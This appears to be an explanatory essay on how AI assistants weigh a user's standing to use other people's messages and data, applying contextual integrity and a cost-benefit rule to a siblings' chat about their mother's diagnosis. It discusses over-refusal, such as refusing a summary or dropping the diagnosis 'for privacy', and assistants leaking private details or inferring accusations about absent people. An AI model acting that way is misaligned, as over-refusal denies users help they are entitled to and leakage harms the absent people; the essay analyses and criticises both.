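# How AI assistants should judge whether a user may use other people's words and data

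## What is at issue when a user shares other people's words

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude work with the text, images and sound their users supply. Much of that material comes from other people or describes them, for example a forwarded email, a meeting transcript or a spreadsheet of customers. Those people are usually not there to say whether they mind, and the assistant cannot check how the user got the material. It must still decide whether to help, how much and how carefully.

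Take a user who pastes in a group chat in which three siblings discuss their mother's diagnosis. The user asks the assistant to

- (a) summarize the chat,
- (b) draft a reply to the sister,
- (c) say whether the brother is hiding something about money, and
- (d) send a summary to someone outside the family.

Request (b) suggests that the user is one of the three siblings, but nothing in the pasted text proves it. The whole exchange is about the mother's health, but she wrote none of it.

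### Third-party content and standing

The chat is third-party content, meaning material that a user gives to an assistant and that other people wrote or that is about them. Such content need not be secret. It often includes the user's own messages, and removing everyone else's would leave half a conversation. *IDP-Bench* (2026) tests how well language models protect information that belongs to several people at once. Its test cases include group chats and contact lists, where sharing one person's data exposes the others.

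The sister, the brother and the mother are absent persons, meaning that their words or data are in the content but they take no part in the conversation with the assistant. In *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of assistants that were built for one person but come to involve more. They trace part of the difficulty to the input format of chat systems, which typically has a single "user" role for everything that comes from a human. A pasted chat therefore reaches the model inside one person's turn, and the model has to work out from the text alone that it concerns four people, three of whom spoke.

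A user has standing when their relation to the content, and to the people in it, makes it proper for them to have a given task done with it. Standing therefore depends on the user, the content and the task, and changing any one of them can change the answer. A cousin who photographed the sister's phone while she was out of the room would not have standing for (a), even with the same chat and the same summary. Nor would the sibling have standing for (a) if the content were the sister's messages to her own therapist. If only the task changed, from (a) to (d), the sibling's standing would be doubtful, because the diagnosis would go to someone whom nobody in the chat was addressing.

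A task description has to include the recipient. A summary for the nurse who coordinates the mother's care and a summary for the brother's employer both fit the wording of (d), and the first is probably fine. Even the type of recipient can be too coarse. *Capable but Careless* (2026), a study of agents that operate a computer on the user's behalf, includes a prompt instructing the agent to identify exactly who will read a message before drafting it. The prompt gives a family group thread as an example of a place that is informal but unsuited to medical or financial detail. That advice is sensible for most family threads but wrong for this one, which was set up for discussing those details.

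An assistant that decides only once, for the whole conversation, whether the user "may have" the chat will therefore get some of the four requests wrong either way. Request (c) is the difficult one. A sibling may surely read the brother's messages, wonder about them, and ask a friend's opinion, but the assistant's answer would be a new claim about the brother, who cannot reply to it, based on a few messages about something else.

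A user can have standing without owning the content or having the consent of everyone who wrote it. The user wrote only some of the messages, and the siblings never agreed to an AI summary, yet few people would say that one of them needs permission to get help following the conversation. Whether the task is proper depends on who passes what information about whom, to whom and on what terms. Standing also does not depend on what the assistant can see. The sibling has it for (a) even if the pasted text shows no sign of it, and the cousin lacks it however convincing the text looks. The assistant has only evidence of standing, and the quality of that evidence depends heavily on how the content arrived.

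### How the content arrives

The oldest way to share other people's words with an assistant is to paste or upload them. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?* (2023) examined ChatGPT conversations that people had shared through ShareGPT, a browser extension, and found that users commonly disclosed other people's data when a task involved friends, colleagues or clients. One user shared an email exchange about complaints over their living conditions and asked what to do next. *Trust No Bot* (2024) also found identifiable information about other people in WildChat, a public dataset of real chatbot conversations. Neither study shows how common the practice is among users overall, and people who volunteer their logs may not be typical. But the practice is ordinary enough. Bustle's *Out Of Ctrl* describes a woman who shows ChatGPT screenshots of her friends' texts and asks for help writing a less abrasive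 reply. Her request is almost identical to request (b).

When a user pastes messages, the assistant sees the text and whatever the user says about it. It may also see names and timestamps, and in a screenshot, which side of the screen each message is on. It cannot tell who is typing, whether the messages are complete or edited, or whether the other people in the conversation know they were shared. The selection is some evidence, since a person picked these messages for this request.

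OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, dealt with this ignorance by having the assistant presume that users have the rights and permissions to provide what they provide. One reason it gives is that the model will often lack the context to judge. OpenAI replaced that version in October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, reviewed the changes and judged the new document similar to the old in philosophy and practice. The presumption is reasonable for (a) and (b), but it concerns the right to supply the chat, which does not settle whether the user may have it sent on to a stranger.

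An assistant may instead read the content from an account the user has connected. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes always-on agents that work across the apps their user chooses to connect. ChatGPT can now also search Apple Messages on a Mac once the person installing the plugin approves. Sataua (2026) noted that the other people in those chats give no such approval.

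An assistant with access to the user's account has better evidence of the user's relation to the content than one given pasted text. Headers show who sent a message, to whom and when, and a thread that lists the user's own number among its members is much stronger evidence than a paste that contains three names. But the person at the keyboard may not be the account holder, since couples share logins and adult children run their parents' mailboxes. The account also won't show that the user's brother asked over the phone for something to be kept private.

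On this route, the user hasn't selected the messages and may have forgotten them or never read them. Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2025) warned in *Privacy Awareness for Information-Sharing Assistants* that assistants with access to emails and documents may share inappropriate information with third parties when no user is supervising. Suppose the sibling asks only for a note telling a neighbour that Sunday's lunch is off. An assistant that searches the messages for a reason to give will find the diagnosis, and if it includes the diagnosis in the note, it has done (d) without being asked. An agent with a whole archive can also carry out request (c) over years of correspondence because, according to Chen and colleagues, it can combine scattered traces from messages, emails and calendars into sensitive inferences about people the user knows.

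The remaining route is live recording, either by note-taking tools in meetings or by wearable assistants that pick up whoever is nearby. If the siblings had talked on a call with a note-taker running, the assistant would have the exchange unedited and in order, perhaps with names from the invitation. The recording might include someone announcing it, but if it doesn't, the assistant cannot tell whether everyone knew they were being recorded. It may also be unsure who said what. Chen and colleagues report cases in which systems mistook a nearby or similar-sounding speaker for the primary user.

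Recordings sometimes capture people who are not in the conversation. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (2025) points out that bystanders neither control nor know how a system processes their speech, and proposes that the model attend only to the main speaker and refuse any question about the others. That rule suits a café, where strangers are talking at the next table. On the siblings' call, it would block (a) outright and leave little of (b), because the sister and brother are not the main speaker either, even though they are participants. A sound file does not mark which speakers are participants and which are bystanders.

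Researchers have mostly studied situations other than a user sharing someone else's words. Chen and colleagues made 123 assignments when they classified the additional people in their 58 studies. Of these, 100 were to people who dealt with an assistant directly, for instance by sharing it or by receiving messages it had helped to write. Another 15 were for sensing, and 8 were for information in another user's materials, which covers both pasted text and connected accounts. These are counts of documented risks, not of how often each situation occurs. Pasted chats are very probably more common in practice than in this literature.

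### Two neighbouring questions

If the brother's last message ends with "delete this and tell nobody", the assistant doesn't have to obey it. The 2025 version of OpenAI's spec gives quoted text, attachments and tool outputs no authority by default, so an instruction inside them counts only as information. That information may still be useful, since it shows what the brother expected when he wrote.

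What the company behind the assistant then does with the chat is also a separate matter, governed by documents such as OpenAI's *Privacy Policy*. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (2026) likewise treats a company's automated scanning, staff review and referral of conversations to the authorities as stages distinct from the conversation itself.

### Refusing the sibling, helping the cousin

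An assistant can err by refusing a user who has standing or by helping one who has none. An over-refusal is declining a request that the assistant should have met, or restricting it needlessly. Refusing to summarize the chat for the sibling is an over-refusal, and so is leaving the diagnosis out of the summary "for privacy". In an example from OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec, a user uploads an alumni directory and asks for a spreadsheet with just the names, class years and phone numbers. The spec lists "Sorry, I can't do that" as a violation.

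An over-refusal mostly hurts the user. The sibling has to reread the whole chat at a bad time, or answers the sister badly. It also hurts the people the refusal was supposed to protect, because the mother needs her children to understand one another and the sister gets the badly worded reply. Refusing (a) protects nobody's privacy, since the user still has the chat.

When the assistant helps a user who lacks standing, the harm falls on people outside the conversation. The mother's illness becomes known to people she did not choose to tell, or a relative starts to treat the brother as a thief. They may never learn that an assistant was involved, so they cannot correct the summary or complain about it. A user who is refused notices at once, and can rephrase, argue or switch to another product. A developer who relies on complaints will therefore hear a lot from refused users and almost nothing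 from the people harmed. Press coverage of leaks pushes developers toward caution, but only for the leaks that somebody discovers.

Leakage is disclosing information to someone who should not have it. It overlaps with helping the wrong user, but it can also happen when both the user and the task are legitimate. A reply to the sister that mentions what the brother told the user in a separate thread is a leak, even though the user had every right to ask for the reply. *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (Loupia, 2026) describes an example from the October 2026 Model Spec in which the information is the user's own. She once told ChatGPT that she was pregnant, and the message she now wants to send her colleagues about changing restaurants must not reveal the pregnancy.

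In the evaluations that Chen and colleagues reviewed, existing assistants disclosed information inappropriately and also withheld information that they could legitimately have shared. More caution across the board would reduce the first kind of mistake but increase the second.

A line of arithmetic shows what is being traded. Let p be the probability, on the evidence available, that the user has standing for the task. Let B be what a user with standing loses if the assistant refuses, and H the harm that its help would add if the user has none. Refusing costs pB on average and helping costs (1 − p)H, so helping is the better choice when

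p / (1 − p) > H / B.

For (a), H is small, because the cousin can read the photographs without help. If H is a tenth of B, the assistant should help whenever p is above 1/11, or about 9%. For (d), H might be ten times B, so p would have to exceed 10/11, or about 91%. The ratios are invented, but they show how an assistant with the same doubt about the same user can be justified in helping with one request and refusing another.

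There are two objections to this formula. First, the benefit B goes to the user while the harm H falls on the mother, who had no say in the exchange. Anyone who thinks it worse to harm a bystander than to withhold a benefit will want to give H extra weight. Second, the formula allows only two answers, but the assistant could do (a) and (b) immediately and ask who the recipient is before doing (d). OpenAI said in 2025 that the assistant should never ask users about their intent in order to decide whether to refuse. Asking who will receive a summary is easier to defend, since the assistant needs to know that anyway to write it.

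## Contextual integrity and the flows that third-party content creates

The question of who passes what information about whom, to whom and on what terms comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) proposed the theory to explain what could be wrong with public surveillance, such as by closed-circuit television or shopper cards. *Privacy in Context* (Radics, 2009), a set of course slides on the article, lists the three principles that guided US privacy law: limit intrusive government agents, restrict access to sensitive information, and keep intruders out of private places. Many customers mind when a shop records their purchases, even though this breaks none of the three principles.

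Nissenbaum argued that every social setting has its own norms for information, and that an information flow violates privacy when it breaks them. A patient who tells a doctor about a rash expects the doctor to mention it to a specialist but not to the patient's boss. She built on the work of the political philosopher Michael Walzer, who held that goods such as money, medical care and public office belong to separate spheres, each with its own rule for who should get what.

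She developed the theory in her 2009 book, also called *Privacy in Context*. In passages posted by Internet2, a US research-network consortium, she argues that people care about whether information flows appropriately, and denies that privacy is a right to control personal information or to restrict access to it. The theory therefore includes no presumption in favour of stopping a flow, as Nissenbaum (2019) says in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*. *Privacy Conductor* (Thornton, Pritom and colleagues, 2026), a design for assistants that search an organization's documents, accordingly treats blocking a flow that the norms permit as a violation of those norms. By that standard, an assistant that won't tell the sibling what the sister wrote has made a privacy error as well as being unhelpful.

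### The five parameters and the test for a new practice

Nissenbaum describes every flow by five parameters:

- the subject, whom the information is about;
- the sender, who passes it on;
- the recipient, who gets it;
- the information type, such as a diagnosis or a salary;
- the transmission principle, the condition under which it passes, such as in confidence, with consent or as the law requires.

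Contextual integrity describes people by their roles, so if the sister in the chat is also a hospital nurse, different norms apply to her at work and at home. Consent is only one of many transmission principles. Nobody asked the mother to approve the siblings' chat, and the principle that governs it is probably something like "among her children, for the sake of her care".

An evaluator who leaves out a parameter can miss how an information flow has changed. Nissenbaum argues that a street camera removes reciprocity, because people can look back at a passer-by but not at whoever is watching the screen. Someone who defends the camera by arguing that any passer-by could see the same people doing the same things overlooks this change.

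*Integrating Differential Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (2024) defines a norm as a tuple of five values and a context as a set of purposes, roles, information attributes, norms and transmission principles. By 2019 Nissenbaum thought she had given purposes too little emphasis. She now treats them as the essence of a context, so the aims of curing disease and relieving pain define healthcare.

To test a new practice, an evaluator first lists the information flows it creates and compares them with existing norms. A mismatch is an apparent violation, as when a priest tells an outsider what someone confessed. The evaluator presumes that the existing norm should stand, but still compares the old and new practices by asking whose interests each serves, how each affects values such as fairness and autonomy, and how well each serves the purposes of the setting.

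The comparison of purposes distinguishes the theory from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. An employer would gain from seeing applicants' medical records and the applicants would lose, so weighing their interests alone might favor either side. Nissenbaum adds that patients who fear exposure lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms their own health and other people's. The same reasoning can count against a patient, since reporting an infectious disease to health officials serves the purposes of healthcare even when the patient objects.

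### A norm written in temporal logic

*Privacy and Contextual Integrity* (Barth, Datta and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, 2006) expresses parts of the theory in temporal logic, which adds operators for earlier and later times to ordinary logic. Privacy rules need these operators because many of their conditions concern the past, such as whether a person agreed, or the future, such as whether the recipient will pass the information on.

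Datta (2018), in *Understanding Privacy and Contextual Integrity*, illustrates the approach with a rule from the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a US law on financial privacy. A financial institution that shares a consumer's non-public information with an unaffiliated company must notify the consumer, either before or afterwards. Suppose p₁ sends p₂ a message containing information of type t about q. In slightly simplified notation, the rule is then

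inrole(p₁, institution) ∧ inrole(p₂, non-affiliate) ∧ inrole(q, consumer) ∧ (t ∈ non-public) → ◆ send(p₁, q, notice) ∨ ◇ send(p₁, q, notice).

The part before the arrow specifies the information type and the roles of the sender, recipient and subject. The part after it is the transmission principle, where ◆ means "at some earlier time" and ◇ means "at some later time". A bank that shares the data on Monday complies if it sends the notice on Friday, but not if it never sends one.

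This is a negative norm, a condition that a flow must meet. A positive norm gives permission. Datta, Blocki and colleagues (2011), in *Understanding and Protecting Privacy*, explain that a flow is acceptable when it satisfies at least one of the positive norms that apply to it and all of the negative ones:

(φ₁⁺ ∨ … ∨ φₙ⁺) ∧ (φ₁⁻ ∧ … ∧ φₘ⁻).

In the siblings' case, a positive norm might allow children to discuss their mother's illness with each other, and a negative norm might forbid them to tell anyone she has asked them not to tell.

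The same researchers later formalized all of the privacy rules in the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), the US law on medical privacy. Most of that law consists of permissions. *GoldCoin* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2024) split HIPAA's Privacy Rule into separate norms to train language models on them, and used 269 norms that permit a disclosure and 40 that forbid one.

Datta and colleagues also dealt with missing information by letting a statement be true, false or unknown. Some statements, such as those about a sender's purpose, stay unknown until a person judges them. Their program checks as much of a policy as the records allow and returns the conditions that remain open. They suggest running it before an action as well as after, so that the person about to send something can see what still needs checking. For request (d), the subject and the information type are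 clear from the chat, and the main thing left to check is the recipient's role.

### The flows from one pasted chat

Sharing content with an assistant creates at least three flows. The upload goes from the user to the assistant and the company that runs it. The reply goes from the assistant to the user. An onward disclosure goes from the assistant to anyone else, either directly or through text it writes for the user to send.

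The table shows these flows for the siblings' chat. Each row gives the five parts of one flow, and bold type marks values that differ from the first row. For brevity, the table covers only the mother's information until request (c), although the siblings' messages are also about the siblings themselves.

| Flow | Sender | Recipient | Subject | Information type | Transmission principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
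| Original chat | siblings | siblings | mother | diagnosis and care | among her children, for her care |
| Upload | user | **assistant and provider** | mother | diagnosis and care | **provider's terms** |
| (a) Summary | **assistant** | user | mother | diagnosis and care | as in the chat |
| (b) Reply, once sent | user | sister | mother | diagnosis and care | as in the chat |
| (c) Opinion on the brother | **assistant** | user | **brother** | **hiding money** | **unsettled** |
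| (d) Summary for an outsider | **assistant** | **outsider** | mother | diagnosis and care | **unknown** |

The upload is the same for all four requests. It has already happened by the time the model reads the request, so no answer can undo it.

In (a), the only change is that the assistant has become the sender. The user was one of the people to whom the siblings addressed the messages, so the summary reaches no new human being. The model of Barth and colleagues makes this precise. As Radics summarizes it, an agent who receives a message adds its content to what the agent already knows. If k is the user's knowledge before the summary and m is the summary, the user's knowledge afterwards is

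k′ = k ∪ content(m).

If the user has read the whole chat, a summary that contains nothing else tells them nothing new. If they skipped some messages, they may learn something from the summary, but the siblings meant those messages for the user too.

The case of the cousin who photographed the sister's phone shows the limit of this argument. A summary for the cousin adds no new human recipient either, because the cousin already has the photographs. But the siblings never addressed the cousin, so the chat reached the cousin in a way that broke the family's norms, and the summary extends that flow. A summary can therefore be part of an improper flow even when it tells the recipient very little that is new.

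Request (b) keeps to the norms of the chat as long as the draft uses only what was said there, because the sister was part of it. Request (d) changes the recipient, and the transmission principle depends on who the new recipient is. If the outsider is the nurse who coordinates the mother's care, the flow serves the purpose of the siblings' conversation and follows an established norm that relatives tell nurses such things. A flow to the brother's employer would serve no family or healthcare purpose.

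Request (c) changes the subject and the information type but not the recipient. The brother wrote about his mother's care, and the assistant's answer would be about his honesty. Nissenbaum's 2019 article discusses such inferences, which derive what she calls higher-order data from lower-order data. She retells a story by the legal scholar Ruth Gavison in which a priest at a party mentions that the first person who ever confessed to him had committed a murder. A man then arrives and says he was the first person to confess to the priest. A guest who hears both remarks can infer that the man committed a murder, which neither remark reveals on its own.

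Nissenbaum argues that permission to hold lower-order data does not extend to whatever follows from it, although companies often assume that it does. A fitness company may properly know someone's weight and exercise habits, but that doesn't entitle it to a prediction of heart disease. People expect strict medical confidentiality for facts of that type, so the inferred fact needs its own norm. By this reasoning, the user's right to read the brother's messages does not settle whether the user should get a finding that he is hiding money. The finding could still be proper, because siblings do speculate about each other. The theory also does not cover part of the danger in (c). Nissenbaum (2007) presented contextual integrity as a framework for evaluating transfers of personal information, but a false accusation would be unfair to the brother even if every transfer behind it were proper.

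The five parameters also leave out what the recipient does with the information. A user might ask for the sister's messages in date order to plan hospital visits, or ask for the same thing to mock her. The sender, recipient, subject and information type would be identical in both cases. Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add a "use" parameter, pointing out that US privacy laws often restrict use as well as disclosure, and Nissenbaum wrote in 2019 that she was increasingly persuaded. Anyone who applies the theory to assistants has a strong reason to accept the addition, or at least to include the purpose in the transmission principle, because the user's standing depends on the task.

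### The assistant as recipient or tool

The table's upload row lists the assistant as a recipient. If the assistant is only a tool, like a spellchecker, that entry is wrong, and in (a) the user is simply rereading the chat with help.

The case for the tool view starts from roles. Nissenbaum's recipients are doctors, friends, priests and employers, and the norms govern what such people may know. An assistant has no place in the family and nobody to tell. If it keeps nothing after the conversation, no person knows more about the mother than before. Treating all software as a recipient would also make every spam filter and translation program a party to private correspondence, and the theory would then flag so many flows that its warnings would be useless. Thornton and colleagues built their system along these lines. Their assistant has exactly the permissions of the person asking and no credentials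 of its own. A separate program decides which documents the assistant gets, without ever reading the wording of the request.

The case for the recipient view starts with the provider, which may store the conversation and let staff review it, so people could read about the diagnosis. Nissenbaum argues that ten people who each glimpse a shopping cart are not equivalent to one party that records its contents, and a provider with millions of pasted chats resembles the party that records. The assistant itself may also retain what it reads. In the model of Barth and colleagues, an agent is something that learns from the messages it receives and can send its own. An assistant with memory across conversations and access to the user's email fits that description, whether or not it has a role in the family. OpenAI's example of the pregnant user who writes to her colleagues about a restaurant makes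 sense only if an assistant can carry a fact from one setting into another.

The two views fit different parts of the table. The provider receives the upload under either view, and whether that flow is acceptable depends on the provider's terms and practices. The tool view works better for the summary in (a), because the assistant doesn't change which people receive the information. The tool view is no longer adequate once the assistant can remember information or send it. An agent that writes to the outsider in (d) is acting as a sender, and the outsider is still not a proper recipient even if the agent is called a tool.

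### Finding out what the norms are

All of this requires knowing the norms, which researchers usually try to identify with surveys. The simplest design keeps four parameters fixed and varies the fifth, such as by asking whether a brother may pass on a diagnosis to his wife, his doctor or his employer. In a factorial survey, researchers vary several features of each scenario at random and estimate the effect of each statistically, so they can study many combinations without showing every participant all of them.

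Nissenbaum reports that people took all five parameters into account in two large factorial studies she ran with Kirsten Martin. Scenarios that left out a parameter were ambiguous, and people filled the gap in different ways. In *Crowdsourced, Actionable and Verifiable Contextual Informational Norms*, Shvartzshnaider, Tong and colleagues (2016) proposed crowdsourcing people's expectations about information flows and translating them into rules that a computer can check.

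Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, ran a factorial experiment with 300 ChatGPT users in the United States. Each participant read 30 short scenarios in which somebody shared the participant's own ChatGPT conversations, and rated each one for how appropriate and how concerning it was. That gave 9,000 judgments on each scale. The scenarios varied seven factors at random:

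- who received the conversations, from a hospital or a charitable foundation to an insurance company or a big tech company;
- where the recipient was based (the United States, the European Union or China);
- the purpose, such as research, advertising or fighting terrorism;
- which conversations the recipient got, such as those about health or about personal relationships;
- whether the participant had been asked for consent, merely informed, or not informed;
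- whether the conversations had been anonymized;
- whether identifying details had been removed.

Only consent, anonymity and the removal of identifying details had detectable effects. Not informing people lowered the appropriateness rating by about 4 points out of 100 compared with asking for consent in advance. Leaving identifying details in lowered it by 2 points, and failing to anonymize lowered it by 1.4. Informing people without asking for consent was rated about as appropriate as asking. Ratings for an insurance company were within half a point of those for a hospital, and ratings for personalized advertising were within a point of those for improving the product.

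Tran and colleagues conclude that users of a new technology judge data sharing by familiar procedural safeguards and care little who the recipient is. If that held generally, it would be a problem for contextual integrity, which gives the recipient and the information type as much weight as the transmission principle. But the participants disliked nearly every scenario, so changing the recipient from a hospital to an insurer could make little difference to their ratings. In the statistical model, the baseline scenario, in which a US hospital gets anonymized conversations with consent and without identifying details, scores 41, below the midpoint of 50. Removing all three safeguards lowers the score to about 34.

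The recipients were also all organizations that had no part in the original conversation. The experiment did not compare recipients such as a sister and an employer, and the shared conversations were always the participant's own. Its results are therefore relevant to what a provider may do after the upload, but hardly relevant to requests (a) to (d).

Another part of the survey is closer to the siblings' case. Participants rated the sensitivity of 14 kinds of personal information, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Chatbot conversations ranked above the contents of emails but below text and phone conversations. When participants were asked whether their chats with bots would stay private, their answers averaged 40 on a scale where 50 is neutral. A user who pastes in a group chat is thus moving other people's words from a channel these participants considered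 more sensitive into one they did not trust to stay private. Their willingness to give a chatbot access to their email in return for more personal answers averaged only 17.

Surveys of this kind are also limited because participants judge a finished description, whereas someone who receives a real request can ask questions, hear new reasons and change their mind. Ebead, Formanek and Leibo (2026) point this out in *A Generative Model of Contextual Integrity*, where they simulated such requests as conversations between two language models, one of which held private information that the other wanted. They separated two conditions that a scenario can easily conflate: whether the situation calls for the information, and whether the person asking is entitled to it. For example, a refund may require a student's bank details, but that doesn't entitle a fellow student to them.

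In the main set of simulations, the holders always shared with the rightful recipient and always withheld when there was neither a need nor an entitled recipient. They wrongly shared more often when the need was real but the asker was the wrong person. An assistant could make the same mistake with request (d) if the user explained that an insurer needs the diagnosis but named a neighbour as the recipient.

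### Missing, unjust and overlapping norms

Critics object that the theory judges flows by norms it does not provide. Thornton and colleagues note that HIPAA may limit who can see a clinical record without determining which nurse in a clinic may open a particular patient's record. Norms are even less defined in informal settings. *Implicit Contextual Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2015) observes that Barth and colleagues assumed explicit norms, well-known contexts and definite roles, and that social networks have none of these. Family chats lack them too, and no family has a long-standing custom about AI summaries.

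Nissenbaum originally proposed comparing a new practice with the older one it replaces. For (a) and (b), the older practice might be showing the messages to a friend and asking what the sister meant. Most people accept this if the friend keeps quiet about it. The comparison shows what is new, since a friend may know the mother and let something slip, while a provider has no connection with her but may keep a copy. Nissenbaum later conceded that many new practices have no reasonable precursor, and held that an evaluator can map the flows and go straight to interests, values and purposes. That is enough for (a), since the mother's care depends on her children understanding one another. It helps less where people disagree about the purposes themselves, which Nissenbaum admits are often the most contested part of a setting.

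Norms can also conflict. The brother may think that "tell nobody" covers everyone outside the chat, while the sister assumes that each of them may confide in a spouse. If a flow must satisfy every negative norm, the strictest person's norm always prevails, and the brother could stop the others from talking to the nurse. That rule suits a statute, because legislators can write exceptions into it. In a family, someone has to decide whose restriction counts before the logic can be applied.

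Another criticism is that existing norms may be unjust. Nissenbaum acknowledges the concern that practices become entrenched because they suit the powerful, and hopes that her comparison will expose such cases. For example, a daughter whose father insists that family business stays in the family might paste his threatening messages into a chat and ask whether they are abusive. Under the existing norm, she should keep silent, but her safety, her autonomy and the purpose of family life all favour letting her ask. The theory reaches the right result here, but only if the assistant weighs these values instead of stopping at the presumption for the existing norm, which favours the father.

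The presumption in favour of existing norms might also help companies that want more data. A company that gets people used to uploading their friends' messages may help create the norm that is later used to excuse this. This objection applies most strongly to the upload, because the provider writes the terms and benefits from them. Nissenbaum has attacked companies for using privacy policies that give people no real control to claim a right to data, so she would not accept such terms as a norm just because users click through them.

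Finally, one exchange can belong to several settings. The siblings' chat belongs to both family life and healthcare, and also to finance once they discuss selling their mother's house. Thornton and colleagues let a role count only in the setting that grants it, so a doctor who is acting as an administrator cannot open patients' charts. By the same rule, a sister who is a nurse takes part in the chat as a sister, so her job gives her no extra right to her mother's hospital file.

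The rule doesn't determine which setting's norms apply to the chat itself. CPS-VO's *Contextual Integrity for Computer Systems* (2019) describes work by Michael Tschantz, with guidance from Nissenbaum, on how smaller contexts combine into larger ones. Their working hypothesis was that a smaller context may take its values from the purpose of the larger one. If the chat is healthcare within family life, the siblings could tell an aunt who wants to help, even though a doctor with the same information could not. But if the mother has asked that the aunt not be told, the family's own norms conflict, and knowing which setting is larger doesn't resolve that conflict.

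## Inferring how the user is related to the content

Even when a family's norms are clear, an assistant can apply them only if it has some idea of who is asking. The siblings' chat is the same text whether a sibling or the cousin pastes it in, so the assistant has to infer the user's relation to the content from cues and decide how much to help while some doubt remains.

### Six relations and their cues

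A participant wrote some of the content. An addressee received it without writing any of it, like a tenant with a letter from the landlord. A custodian holds it because of a role, such as a manager with staff reviews or a carer with a patient's diary. A delegate works on it for someone else, as a secretary or translator does. A chance recipient got it without trying, for instance through a misaddressed email. An intruder got it by bypassing someone who was entitled to withhold it.

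| Relation | Cues that point to it | Who else could produce the same cues |
|---|---|---|
| Participant | The user's name is among the authors; the user asks "what should I say back?" | Someone holding a participant's phone |
| Addressee | The greeting or the "To" line matches the account name; the user asks "what do they want from me?" | A housemate who opened the letter |
| Custodian | The file has identical fields for many people; it has case numbers; the product is for personnel staff | An employee looking up a colleague out of curiosity |
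| Delegate | The user writes "my boss needs this by noon"; the pages carry the running numbers that lawyers stamp on evidence | Someone who falsely says they act for a relative |
| Chance recipient | The greeting names a stranger; the user says the message came by mistake | Someone who would rather not say how they got it |
| Intruder | The user describes getting past a passcode; the file looks like a log from phone-monitoring software | A lawyer with evidence from a case |

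Most of these cues are weak on their own. A matching name is mild evidence that the user took part in the conversation, and a mismatch is even weaker evidence that they didn't, since people use nicknames in chats and initials on accounts. First-person references are more useful when they fit the content in detail. If the user writes "my sister is annoyed that I missed the appointment", and the sister in the chat is annoyed with one brother about exactly that, the user is probably that brother, although a cousin in the same chat could have read the messages and written the same sentence.

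A file's format can suggest how the user is related to its content, but it can also mislead. An exported chat usually lists people under the names saved on the exporter's phone, so an author called "Mum" suggests that one of her children made the export. A photograph of a screen suggests that the user could not take a screenshot on that device. The user may be a cousin looking at someone else's phone, but may also be an older person who never learned how to take screenshots, or an employee whose work laptop blocks copying.

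The product the assistant runs in can indicate how the user is related to the content better than anything in the text. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's description of the character and behaviour it wants from its models, uses the term "operators" for those who build products on Anthropic's platform. If an operator states that its product serves family-law solicitors, a pasted quarrel between spouses is probably evidence in a case. In a general-purpose app, the same quarrel more likely involves the user.

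There may be no person typing. OpenAI (2025) says that developers can also use the "user" role in its message format as a catch-all for data they want to give the model, and that the assistant cannot know whether an application built on its models has an end user distinct from the developer. A batch of a thousand emails with no first-person remark may come from a program, and then the operator's stated purpose is nearly all the evidence the assistant has.

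Knowing how a user is related to the content doesn't settle whether they have standing to use it in a particular way. A manager who properly holds the staff's sickness records has no standing to have them turned into jokes for a leaving party. A chance recipient of an email may ask for help telling the sender about the mistake, but not for a list of everything useful in it. A woman who reads threats against her on her partner's phone is an intruder by the definition above, but she still has a strong claim to help in judging how much danger she is in.

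### Why access is evidence but not proof

Most people who can open a mailbox own it, and most people who have a copy of a family chat belong to the family, so access is some evidence of how a user is related to the content. Learning that a randomly chosen person has a chat between siblings makes it far more likely that the person is one of those siblings.

Everyone who asks an assistant about a chat has the chat, whether or not they took part in it, so having it doesn't help the assistant tell these users apart. Only the kind of access does, which makes a thread in a connected account stronger evidence that the user took part than pasted text is.

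Having access to content also doesn't prove that a user may use it. A payroll clerk may be able to open the chief executive's file because the software gives every clerk the same access, yet the company may forbid opening it without a reason. Access is even weaker evidence of permission at home, because the person best placed to read someone's messages without permission is usually a partner or relative who knows the passcode.

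### A rule for helping under doubt

Since no cue removes the doubt, the assistant has to act on a probability. The arithmetic in the first section compared what refusal costs a legitimate user with the harm that help would add. It is useful to split that harm in two. Let

- p be the chance that the user lacks standing (the earlier formula used p for the opposite chance);
- b be the benefit to a legitimate user;
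- h be the harm an illegitimate user can do;
- c be the share of that harm that the assistant adds.

Helping then brings an expected benefit of (1 − p)b and an expected added harm of phc. The assistant should help when

(1 − p)b > phc.

Adding pb to both sides gives b > p(b + hc), so helping is worthwhile as long as p is below the threshold

p* = b / (b + hc).

Suppose that 1,000 people each paste a family chat and ask how to reply, and that 10 of them were not in the chat they pasted. Suppose also that help is worth 1 unit to each participant, and that each outsider would do 20 units of harm with the assistant's help, of which only 10% depends on that help. All of these numbers are illustrative. The share is low because an outsider who wants to make trouble in the family already has the chat and can write a message alone. Helping everyone gives the 990 participants a benefit of 990 and adds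 harm of 10 × 20 × 0.1 = 20, for a net gain of 970. Refusing everyone gives a net gain of 0 and does not prevent the other 180 units of harm.

The threshold is 1 / (1 + 2), or about 0.33, so refusal is the better policy only if more than a third of the askers are outsiders.

Nobody knows the true proportion of outsiders, but the answer would be the same even if the guess of 1% were too low by a factor of 30. The value of c matters more. If c were 1, the threshold would fall to 1/21, or about 5%. With 100 outsiders among the 1,000, helping everyone would yield 900 − 200 = 700 when c is 0.1, and 900 − 2,000 = −1,100 when c is 1. An assistant that blames itself for everything an outsider might do with a chat will therefore refuse many people it should help. The value of c depends mainly on the task.

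### What the rule leaves out

Some rights cannot easily be weighed against other people's benefits. If the content is the sister's letters to her therapist, telling her that 990 other users got good advice does not justify using her letters. One way to respect such rights is to exclude requests that would violate them and apply the rule only to the rest.

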